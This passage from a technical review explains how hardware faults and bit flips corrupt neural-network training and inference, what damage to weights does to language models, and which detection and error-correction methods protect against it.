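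Testing chips before installing them isn't enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter showed the defect during initial testing, and 40% first showed it after around a year of use. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of defective devices, while temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked normal. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear in the circuits, whereas Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which take time to appear.

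Memory is occasionally the cause. Zheng and colleagues ruled it out in their cases, but Lei and colleagues traced one machine's faults to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that the error-correcting code should have caught but didn't.

### How a wrong number spreads through training

In each training step, every machine runs the model on its own batch of text (the forward pass), then works backwards to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The machines average their gradients and use the result to update their copies of the weights. An error on one machine can therefore enter every copy, and the copies will still match.

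Some errors crash the program, but often in a misleading place. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that miscalculated an index, the number that identifies a position in a table. The program crashed a few lines later, when it used the index to read memory out of bounds. The code there was correct, and engineers can spend days or weeks on such failures looking for a software bug.

Other errors leave training apparently normal. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The worst error changed the gradient by 5.1% of its size. During pretraining, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts) was nearly the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for a specific task), most faulty machines produced models about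 as accurate as the healthy machine's. The answers from these models differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently.

The exception was one faulty machine whose model scored zero on a reading-comprehension task, while the healthy machine's model reached 91% accuracy. The faulty machine's training loss jumped near the end of the run, which left no time to recover. Models on other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* likewise found that the harm depends strongly on how stable training is when the error occurs.

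The damage also depends on which bit flips. GPUs often store numbers in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and seven for the digits. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, and only flips in the exponent did measurable harm. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2^128, so a gradient of 0.001 becomes about 3 × 10^35. Flipping the same bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number to nearly zero, which usually does little damage.

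In their experiments, errors in the forward pass mostly faded, while errors in the backward pass corrupted the weights directly. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an important exception in the forward pass. Language models use two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage, while errors in most other places caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. An operator who watches only the loss would miss the more harmful errors.

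Both groups injected far more faults than real hardware produces and used models much smaller than commercial ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a large simulation of defects in a GPU's circuits, found that single-bit flips are a minority of the resulting bit errors. The two groups' experiments are therefore better evidence of where models are vulnerable than of how often training goes wrong.

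### What detection costs

Matrix multiplication has a built-in cross-check. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second, 11 and 15, gives the same two numbers. If a fault turned the 22 into 26, the first row of the product would add up to 45 instead of 41, which would reveal the error. For large matrices, this check takes a tiny fraction of the work of the full multiplication.

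Ma and colleagues couldn't reliably detect errors on their faulty machines with such checksums. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults were outside the multiplication circuits. Lei and colleagues point out that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic also makes the two sums disagree even when nothing is wrong. Their system, AEGIS, calculates the sums at higher precision and repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares results that training already calculates twice.

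| Method | Extra running time | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues: checksums and repeated results | 0.86% with sampling, up to 2.6% with full checking | Production training on about 10,000 GPUs; full checking on up to 1,024 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues: look for sudden jumps in weight updates, then redo the step | About 1% | Injected faults on one GPU |
| Xia and colleagues: recalculate queries and keys, monitor the rest, rescale gradients | 1.65–6.76% | Injected faults in two small models |
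| Full duplication | Up to 100%, or twice the hardware | |

Models trained with the method of Altenbernd and colleagues reached the same final loss after injected faults as undamaged models. Without the method, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.

AEGIS has the strongest evidence because it caught real faults in real training. Other checks found only one faulty GPU that it had missed, in a part of the model it didn't cover, though Lei and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may have escaped every check. In production, AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications. Sampling works because a defective chip keeps making errors, so a later check can still catch it, but some corrupted steps will get through first. The latest checkpoint may then be corrupted too, in which case engineers have to go back to an older one.

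Skipping detection can take far more computation. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU's errors show up in the loss on only one step in 10,000, finding that GPU by the usual method, rerunning the job, could take as much computation as three complete training runs. Their method makes training exactly repeatable, which slows it by less than 0.01%, and then has two groups of machines process the same data. A mismatch points to the group with the bad GPU, and training can resume without that group within an hour.

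### Near-perfect parts and noisy ones

A little error correction is enough for digital computers only because their components rarely fail. If memory cells gave the wrong bit once in a hundred reads, 47% of unprotected 64-bit words would contain an error, and the server code would still leave 16% of words with errors it could not correct. At the failure rates of cortical synapses, the code would be useless. A brain built from such synapses needs something closer to von Neumann's bundles or the grid code, which use many cells for each value.

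Computers also gain more reliability from each extra part than brains do. The 12.5% of extra memory makes uncorrectable errors millions of times rarer, while averaging over 12.5% more neurons would reduce the error in a quantity by only about 6%. But each part of a brain uses few resources, and brains often don't need exact values. The computer's small overhead also excludes the resources used to make its parts so reliable, including wide voltage margins, factories and testing.

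The cortex loses thousands of neurons a day without stopping, while one failed GPU can halt 16,000 others until engineers replace it and reload a checkpoint. But the reload restores every weight exactly, a recovery no brain can make after a stroke. Memory codes and checkpoints protect every bit regardless of its purpose, so a weight that helps a model refuse a dangerous request gets the same protection as one that helps it spell. Once training has built a wrong value into the weights, the memory code and every later checkpoint preserve it too.

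## What damage to its weights does to a neural network

Memory codes, checkpoints and error checks keep most wrong numbers out of a neural network, but some get through. How much harm one does depends on how far it is from the correct value and how heavily the rest of the network relies on it.

### How one flipped bit changes a weight

GPUs often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven digit bits. If the last bit of a weight of 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 0.504, which makes no practical difference. If the top exponent bit flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10^38. The float16 format has only five exponent bits, so it can't hold such large numbers.

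| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | Result in bfloat16 | Result in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Top digit bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last digit bit | 0.504 | 0.5005 |

Flipping one bit of a weight of 0.5 leaves a number between −0.5 and 1 for fifteen of the sixteen bits, in both bfloat16 and float16. The exception is the top exponent bit, which is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, and so in almost all weights. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128 in bfloat16 and by 65,536 in float16.

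When damage makes a weight enormous, its unit's total depends almost entirely on one input. In language models, the harm also spreads to other units. These models normalize the numbers they pass between layers, dividing them by their overall size, so one giant number pushes all the others towards zero. A weight that shrinks to nearly nothing usually does much less harm, because the unit loses only one of its thousands of inputs.

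Developers often store a finished model's weights as 8-bit integers instead. Each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a step size that a group of weights shares. With a step of 1/128, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64, and the worst possible flip turns it into −64, or −0.5. Developers usually choose the step so that the largest weight in the group just fits, which means no flip can change a weight by much more than the size of that largest weight.

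### What single flips do to language models

Researchers study such errors by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a running system to see what happens. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per trial in three open language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, run in float16. The flip changed either an intermediate result, as a fault in the processor's arithmetic would, or a stored weight. They chose the locations at random and ran ten trials per question on 13 tasks, from multiple-choice questions to mathematics and programming. The experiments used about 3,000 GPU-hours.

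Averaged over the three models, the largest loss of accuracy was 4.2 percentage points on a multiple-choice task and 5.0 points on a task where the model had to write out its answer. Most losses were under 2 points.

These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very harmful ones. Without faults, one of the models scored 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 63% when the top exponent bit of an intermediate result flipped, and at least 80% when any other bit flipped. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in sixteen, so that bit alone would lower the average by about 1.3 points, which matches the average loss in the trials with random bits.

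The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the multiple-choice tasks, the first token determined the answer, so later faults had almost no effect. In longer answers, a wrong intermediate result directly affects one step, while a wrong weight affects every step that follows. On one programming test, flips in intermediate results while the models were reading the question reduced average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and flips in weights reduced it to 38.2%. Huang and colleagues also examined one mathematics problem closely and found that faults at most steps did no harm, but faults at two steps cut accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that such steps produce the numbers in a calculation, not filler words like "the".

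A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each input, so it has spare weights at any given moment. In Huang and colleagues' tests of one such model, 70 to 80% of the experts were idle. On a set of school science questions, flips in its weights lowered its score by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary model from the same series. A single error in the router, the part that picks the experts, could badly degrade the model, but the router has less than 0.1% of the weights, so random flips rarely hit it.

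A bit flip can also hit the program that runs the model. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in a GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the values an instruction is working on, including memory addresses as well as the model's numbers. The study covered six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights, with 4,000 runs per model. With one flip, 21.7% of runs either crashed or produced different text from the undamaged model. With eight flips, 85.6% did. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of spoiling a run, eight flips would spoil 1 − 0.783^8, or 86%, of runs. The faults therefore don't seem to have made one another much worse.

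At almost every bit position, flips caused far more crashes than silent errors, which are the more dangerous kind of failure. Flips in the lower bits silently changed the output less than 1% of the time. Flips in the top exponent bit did so about 23 to 24% of the time in the GPT-2 and Llama models. In one run, such a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37, and later calculations spread the error.

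The two studies differ on which layers are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when faults hit the last three or four blocks of layers, after which little of the network remains to correct them. Chai and colleagues found the highest error rate, close to 30%, in the first layer of one Llama model. Developers therefore can't assume that the most fragile layers will be the same in another model or under another type of fault.

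Both studies put at least one fault into every faulty run, so they measure how much harm a fault does once it gets past the hardware's protections, not how often faults get past them.

### Two hundred thousand flips at once

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights. They stored the roughly 85 million weights in its main layers as 8-bit integers and gave each bit a 3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of flipping. Each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits and changed about one in 400 of those weights.

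Liu and Chen measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed near its normal level. In 26 trials (5.2%) it rose above 100, which they counted as catastrophic, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442.

Liu and Chen examined some of the catastrophic trials and found single bits that could reproduce the collapse on their own. If every collapse came from one such bit, a 5.2% failure rate would imply about 180 critical bits among the roughly 680 million in those layers. A single random flip would then hit a critical bit about once in four million tries, so a test with a thousand single random flips would almost certainly show no collapse.

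### Why most damage does little

Part of the explanation is that random errors cancel. Suppose a unit has *n* inputs of equal size *a*, and noise changes each weight by a typical amount *σ*. If the errors are independent, the unit's total is off by about

$$\sigma a \sqrt{n}$$

If every error pushed the total in the same direction, the total would be off by *σan*. That is √*n* times the typical error from random noise, or 64 times for a unit with 4,096 inputs. Random errors almost never line up this way, but deliberate damage can make them do so.

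Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, saw the same contrast in whole models. They added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every weight of several models with around 7 or 8 billion weights, and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. As they increased the noise, scores stayed almost constant, then collapsed. They call the flat region a basin. For one model and one safety test, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level of *σ* = 0.01. In the most harmful direction, scores collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

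Larger models had wider basins. In a model with only half a billion weights, performance declined gradually, with no clear flat region. Larger models therefore tolerated more noise but failed with less warning. The simulated neural circuits of Barrett and colleagues also show few signs of failure before they reach their recovery boundary.

The flat region depends partly on how researchers measure performance. In these tests, a model chose its highest-scoring token at each step, and small errors in the scores usually didn't change which token scored highest. Choosing a token this way removes small errors much as a logic gate removes noise from a voltage. When a test measured the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, performance changed smoothly with noise. Chen and colleagues don't think token choice explains all of the flat region, because inside the basin a model often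 wrote different sentences and still reached the right answer.

Rounding does less damage than noise because it limits the size of every error. With 8-bit integers, rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, or about 0.4% of the largest weight in its group. Huang and colleagues applied a simple form of 8-bit rounding to the weights in one type of layer and to the numbers those weights multiply. The model's accuracy on the science questions fell from 85.2% to 84.4%.

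Models also keep working after many of their weights are removed. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that the smallest 30 to 50% of a language model's weights can be set to zero without retraining. Beyond a sharp threshold, performance collapses, as it does with noise.

### Making up for a missing part

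Later layers can partly compensate when an earlier component stops working. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one of a model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so practice at working with missing parts can't be the whole explanation.

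Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the score of the correct next token fell. If the head had directly added 0.5 to the score but the score fell by only 0.2, the rest of the model had restored 0.3. They found such repair in models of many sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes restored more than the head had added, so the correct token scored higher without the head.

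Normalization does some of this repair automatically. Let *S* be the size of the model's final list of numbers before the removal and *S′* its size afterwards. If the head's direct contribution changes by Δ*h* and nothing else reacts, the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta h$$

Removing a useful head usually makes the numbers in the list smaller overall, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the list grows. Suppose the divisor falls from *S* to *S′*, with *S*/*S′* = 1.02, the score was 15 and the head contributed 0.5. The score then changes by 15 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 1.02 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so normalization alone makes up for more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair.

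*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes dormant backups, components that seem unimportant until the main ones are removed. It identifies them by measuring how much more each component matters after that removal. The method recovered known backups in GPT-2 Small and was also applied to eight other models.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied how four models label statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the signal from these neurons, they turned it down in steps and measured what 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution *E* followed a straight line:

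$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *λ* is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constants *b* and *γ* differ between components. In 52 of the 68 components, *γ* was negative, so the component pushed against the verdict in proportion to the signal. If *b* is 0.5 and *γ* is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone. Losing the signal therefore also removes some of the opposition to the verdict, which makes the damage look smaller than it was.

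The two accounts may be compatible. A component with *b* = 2 and *γ* = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is removed, so it would look like a dormant backup even though its response was built in. The size of the normalization effect is also unsettled, since Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

The neural circuits Barrett and colleagues describe similarly rely on a mechanism that exists before the damage, since the inhibition that lets them compensate is there before any neuron dies. But those circuits can restore a signal almost completely, whereas repair in language models is patchy. The experiments on language models tested only missing or ordinary signals, so they don't show that later layers could compensate for a weight of 10^38.

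### Weights a model can't do without

In the collapses that Liu and Chen traced, the critical bits belonged to weights that received input from the same channel, one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. Its values reached about 6, while those in most other channels stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a weight is wrong by Δ*w* and its input is *x*, the unit's total is wrong by

$$\Delta y = x\,\Delta w$$

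The same error in a weight therefore did about 30 times as much damage in this channel as in its neighbors.

Many language models have such outliers, which researchers call massive activations. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they arise in a single layer from normalization combined with the weights of that layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The token that carries them has very similar properties across inputs, so a wrong weight that multiplies such an outlier may do harm whatever the user asks.

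Removing certain weights, which researchers call super weights, can be enough to severely damage a language model. When Subramanian and colleagues set previously identified super weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, its perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73% to 61%. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss most of the damage to a model's ability to write.

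Performance, measured by perplexity, also collapsed in three other models where earlier work had located super weights. In five more models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily important. Those models may have no super weights, or size may be a poor guide to where they are.

Changing weights modestly can do as much harm as removing them. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that multiplying one weight by 10 in LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, raised its perplexity to 4,363. Disturbing one particular channel throughout the model made it write nonsense, while disturbing a randomly chosen channel did not.

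Many of the largest weights are in layers that compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one, including eight of the ten largest in OLMo-1B. Huang and colleagues also found that these layers were the most fragile part of the last block, while the layers that expand the list were the most resilient. They suggest that expansion spreads an error over many numbers and compression concentrates it.

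### How far an error can spread

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how much damage a network can take in the worst case. Suppose a network has one layer of neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Its answers are always within *ε′* of the right value, and the task allows an error of *ε*. Losing a neuron changes the answer by at most *w*, the largest weight between that layer and the output. The network can therefore lose any *N* neurons as long as

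$$N \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w}$$

If *ε* − *ε′* is 0.08 and the largest weight is 0.01, the guarantee covers the failure of any eight neurons. If one weight is 0.1, it covers no failures, even if every other weight is tiny. A network with uneven weights may survive most losses, but it isn't guaranteed to survive all of them.

In a deeper network, each later layer can enlarge the error. If *f* neurons fail in layer *l* of a network with *L* layers, the error at the output is at most

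$$C f K^{L-l}\, w_{L+1} \prod_{j=l+1}^{L} N_j w_j$$

Here *C* is the largest value that a faulty neuron can transmit, *K* is the steepest slope of the function each neuron applies to its total input, *N_j* is the number of neurons in layer *j*, and *w_j* is the largest weight leading into that layer. With *K* = 1, 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.02, the error can double at every layer and grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. If the largest weight is 0.005, the error halves at every layer.

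The bound is useless if *C* is unlimited, because a single neuron that can send any value can then push any network's output arbitrarily far off. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that each connection has a limited capacity, as biological synapses do. They also derive a similar bound for reduced precision, where every neuron's output is slightly wrong.

Worst cases are rare, so El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, worked out a bound on the average error by replacing the largest weights with average ones. They tested it on random networks and on small ones that recognized handwritten digits. Errors stopped growing in networks whose units level off at a maximum output. In a four-layer network whose units pass on any positive total in full, multiplying every weight by ten multiplied the error by about 10,000. El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded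 that networks with small, evenly distributed weights are the most robust. A language model with super weights is far from meeting that description.

Testing every combination of failures isn't a practical alternative to such formulas. With only 48 neurons and up to five failures, the tests took about two months on the researchers' computer.

The bounds are useful for identifying what makes a network fragile, especially a few dominant weights and values with no upper limit, but they don't predict what will happen in a large language model. Such a model has dozens of layers with thousands of units each, so the product in the formula can become enormous. The formula also leaves out attention, normalization and compensation by later layers.

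### Why a neuron can't fail as badly as a number

Damage to brains follows much the same pattern. Most scattered losses do little harm, but a few particular ones do severe harm. Losing one small group of neurons, for example, causes narcolepsy. Super weights are an even smaller fraction of a model than those neurons are of a brain.

A single faulty part can cause a much larger error in a neural network than in a brain. A dead neuron sends nothing, and a malfunctioning one can fire only up to its maximum rate. Each spike releases a limited number of vesicles onto a limited number of receptors. In the cortex, a receiving neuron also has thousands of other inputs, which limits the effect of any one faulty neuron. Brain activity can still run out of control, as in a seizure, but this takes many neurons firing together. In a neural network, one flipped bit can change a bfloat16 weight to 10^38,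 and the arithmetic treats the result as a valid number.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits their size, somewhat as a synapse's strength is limited, and Huang and colleagues found that quantized integers recovered from bit flips better than float16, float32 or bfloat16. However, single bit flips made OPT-125M collapse even though its weights were 8-bit integers. Limiting the weights wasn't enough, because the values they multiplied could still be 30 times larger than neighboring values.

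## Ways to protect neural networks and what they cost

An error-correcting memory code protects every bit of a neural network equally, although most bits hardly matter and a few can ruin the model. Engineers can reduce this mismatch by making the network depend less on any one number, or by focusing repairs on the errors that do the most harm.

### Training with missing parts

Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, switches off a random selection of units at every training step. Its original purpose was to stop networks from memorizing their training examples, but it also keeps them from relying on a few units. Take a unit that adds up contributions *w_i x_i* and should produce the total *t*. Suppose training removes each contribution with probability *p* and enlarges the rest by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average total the same. The average squared error is then

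$$\left(t - \sum_i w_i x_i\right)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is large when the total depends on a few big contributions. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the contributions add up to 1. The second term is 0.11 if a single input supplies the whole total, and 0.0011 if a hundred inputs each supply a hundredth. Training therefore favors an even spread, which El Mhamdi and colleagues also found to be the most robust arrangement.

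Adding random noise during training has a similar effect. *Quantum Tunneling-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) traces this idea to a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop, and warns that most such methods assume bell-curve noise centered on the correct value. Hardware errors that drift in one direction violate that assumption.

Neither method takes extra memory or time after training, but both make training more demanding. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) measured this effect in language models. They trained thousands of models with 8 million to 930 million weights. Both during and after training, random blocks of four numbers dropped out of the models' matrix multiplications, each with a probability *p* that ranged from 0 to 20%.

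They expressed the result as useful capacity. If a model with a billion weights predicts text only as well as an ordinary model with 400 million weights on perfect hardware, its useful capacity is 40%. Let *N* be the model's size, *η* the size of the equivalent ordinary model, and *n* = ln(*N*/40 million). With unlimited training data, their fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N} = -c_0 - c_1 n + c_2 n^2$$

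where the constants depend on the fault rate. Capacity falls at first as models grow, then recovers beyond a certain size. Simple repetition would not produce this pattern. A larger model has more parts that can fail, so repetition needs more and more copies of each value, and the useful share shrinks towards zero. In a distributed code, such as the grid code in the brain, redundancy can stay a fixed share of the whole at any size. McCourt and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that training finds codes of this kind.

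The curve can't continue forever, because capacity can't exceed 100%. The largest commercial models are at least a hundred times the size of the largest one in the experiment, and McCourt and colleagues estimate that a test at that scale would take about 10^8 GPU-hours. They also found that models trained with faults need more text to reach the same performance as models trained without them, and that the ratio between the two amounts grows with the length of the training run.

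Models trained without faults did badly on the same unreliable arithmetic, and at high enough fault rates, more training data made them worse. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training. The protection is limited to roughly the conditions used in training, so training with missing numbers does not protect a model against a weight of 10^38.

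### Limits on activations

Neurons have a maximum firing rate, and engineers can give artificial units a similar limit. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes a tool called Ranger that does this. Engineers first run the undamaged network on ordinary inputs and record the range of values in each layer. They then insert a step that forces any value outside the range back inside it. An error can still grow in the calculations between these units, so Ranger also adds limits to some later layers.

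The version of this remedy that takes the least computation adds little more than a comparison for each number. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports that a selective form of the remedy, applied to the attention layers of medium-sized models, added 14.3% to running time on average, while running the calculations twice added 62.5%. Tighter limits catch more faults but start to cut off legitimate values, which lowers accuracy.

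A value inside the limits can still be wrong. If one limit covers a whole layer and is high enough for the outlier channel that Liu and Chen found, a fault in an ordinary channel can produce a value 30 times too large without exceeding it.

### Rotating the weights

Liu and Chen deal with such outliers by spreading them over many channels. A layer multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a table of weights *W*. Let *Q* be a rotation, a table of numbers that mixes the channels without changing the overall length of the list, and let *Q*ᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Then

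$$xW = (xQ)(Q^{\mathsf T}W)$$

so rotating the inputs one way and the weights the other leaves the answer unchanged. Mixing two channels with values 6 and 0 gives 4.24 and 4.24. Repeated over 512 channels, the same operation turns a value of 6 into about 0.27 in each. A flipped bit in any one weight then meets an input of ordinary size. To save time, Liu and Chen mix the channels with the largest values most thoroughly and leave the others less mixed.

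One test of rotation used four language models whose main layers stored weights as 8-bit integers. Each bit had a 3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of flipping, which meant over 15 million flips per trial in the larger models. Without protection, perplexity rose above 100 in 1 to 34 of the 1,000 trials run on each model. With rotation, it never rose above 16. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

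Rotation added 0.1 to 0.6% to storage, 5 to 14% to the time needed to read a prompt, and 0.5 to 10% to the time needed to write each new token. A rotation that developers already use to compress models protected them equally well against random flips, so developers who compress models this way may already get much of the protection. Neither rotation protects the normalization weights, the tables that turn words into numbers, or the step sizes that scale the stored integers.

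The same test shows why detecting damage isn't enough. A rival method called RADAR, designed for rare errors, stores a short check value for every 512 weights and suppresses any group that fails the check. At this error rate, about 70% of groups contain at least one flipped bit, so RADAR removed much of the model and failed in every trial.

### Codes that ignore small errors

Ordinary error-correcting codes for memory protect every bit of a weight equally, although a flip in the top exponent bit usually changes the weight far more than a flip in the last bit. GPU memory stores 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, an overhead of 6.25%, and some errors still cannot be corrected. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) attributes 72 of the interruptions in the Llama 3 training run to such errors.

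RangeGuard uses the same 16 bits differently. It gives each value a short label for the range it falls in, such as "between 0.25 and 1", and calculates check bits only for the labels. When a processor reads the data back, the memory circuit recalculates the labels. If a flip has turned 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, the new label doesn't match the check bits, so the circuit recovers the original label and substitutes a typical value from that range. Restoring a 32-bit piece of data exactly can take 64 check bits, but restoring its 4-bit label takes eight.

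The method replaces a disastrously wrong number with a slightly wrong one. One version can repair two damaged pieces per block, with up to 64 wrong bits between them. In tests by Ko and colleagues, a Llama model with about a billion weights kept working with one bit in a million wrong, or roughly 20,000 flips in its weights. Without protection, the model could lose much of its accuracy from a single flip in a critical position. The method needs no extra storage and adds very little running time, but it requires a new memory circuit and leaves small errors within a range.

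### Codes inside the weights

Other methods put the redundancy into the weights. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, February 2026) describes a code of this kind that works with real numbers instead of bits. The method adjusts a trained layer so that its weights satisfy certain sums. One rule makes the last row of the weight table equal to minus the sum of the other rows, so every column adds up to zero. For example, a column might hold 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.7. If the 0.4 becomes 4.4, the column adds up to 4 and the layer's outputs no longer add up to zero, so summing the outputs once while the network is running reveals the error.

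This rule alone doesn't identify the bad weight, so Lu and colleagues add several hundred random sums that must also equal zero. To repair the layer, they solve

$$\min_E \sum |E_{ij}| \quad \text{such that } \tilde H - E \text{ obeys every rule}$$

where *H̃* is the damaged table of weights and *E* is the correction. Minimizing the total size of the correction favors solutions that change only a few weights, which is the right choice when errors are rare. The method can also correct arithmetic errors, because once the weights are right, the layer's true output follows from them.

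In one test, Lu and colleagues protected the last layer of an image classifier, which has 5,120 weights. Accuracy stayed near its undamaged level of 93% with up to 210 of those weights wrong. The code adds no weights but constrains the existing ones. By a simple count, its 512 column sums and 500 random sums remove about a fifth of the layer's degrees of freedom. Lu and colleagues were surprised that constraining the column sums did no harm. The reason, in the last layer, is that adding the same numbers to every row shifts the scores of all ten classes equally, so the highest score stays highest. This doesn't hold for hidden layers, though a small digit-recognition network with a protected first layer also lost almost no accuracy.

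Solving the repair problem takes far more computation than decoding an ordinary memory code. Lu and colleagues also protected only one layer at a time, in networks much smaller than a language model.

A scheme from November 2026 aims to handle much heavier damage. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, flip bits in one layer at a time to find the fragile layers, then protect those that hold the most sensitive 20 to 40% of the weights. Each codeword covers the top few bits of 12 or 16 of these weights, 48 bits in all, and has 88 ordinary parity (check) bits that can repair up to 12 errors. The parity is hidden in the lowest bits of weights in the sturdier layers, where the network can tolerate small changes. A secret key determines how the parity is hidden, and can also scatter neighboring weights over different codewords so that a burst of errors doesn't overwhelm one of them.

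The scheme takes no extra memory, but the hiding places run out when the protected layers hold more than about 48% of the weights. Results for image classifiers were good even with 12% of the bits wrong in the protected layers:

| Model and test | Undamaged accuracy | Accuracy with 12% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 88.1% | 87.6% |
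| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 53.2% |

Language models fared worse on tests of knowledge. With 6% of bits wrong, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, stayed at 7.72, but its score on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues explain that in the multiple-choice runs some of the parity was in the fragile layers, where errors could hit it too. They tested language models only up to 8% of bits wrong.

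The strongest results therefore depend on the layers that carry the parity bits having no errors. At a 12% error rate, the 48 protected bits of a codeword contain about six errors on average, well within the limit of 12. If errors can also occur in the parity bits, the code is dependable only while fewer than about 9% of bits are wrong. With a 12% error rate everywhere, ResNet-18 still scored 89.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8% for an unprotected copy.

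Sometimes corruption gets past every such code, and engineers then have to find it. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) compares a damaged language model with a clean copy to find where the numbers passing between layers diverge, then restores only the affected weights. Without a clean copy, it scales each block's contribution to between 0.6 and 1.4 times its normal size and measures how the model's errors change. The block whose scaling changes the errors most is probably the damaged one. For a model with 32 blocks, this takes 256 test runs. Scaling down the damaged block limits the harm but also weakens any useful work it still does.

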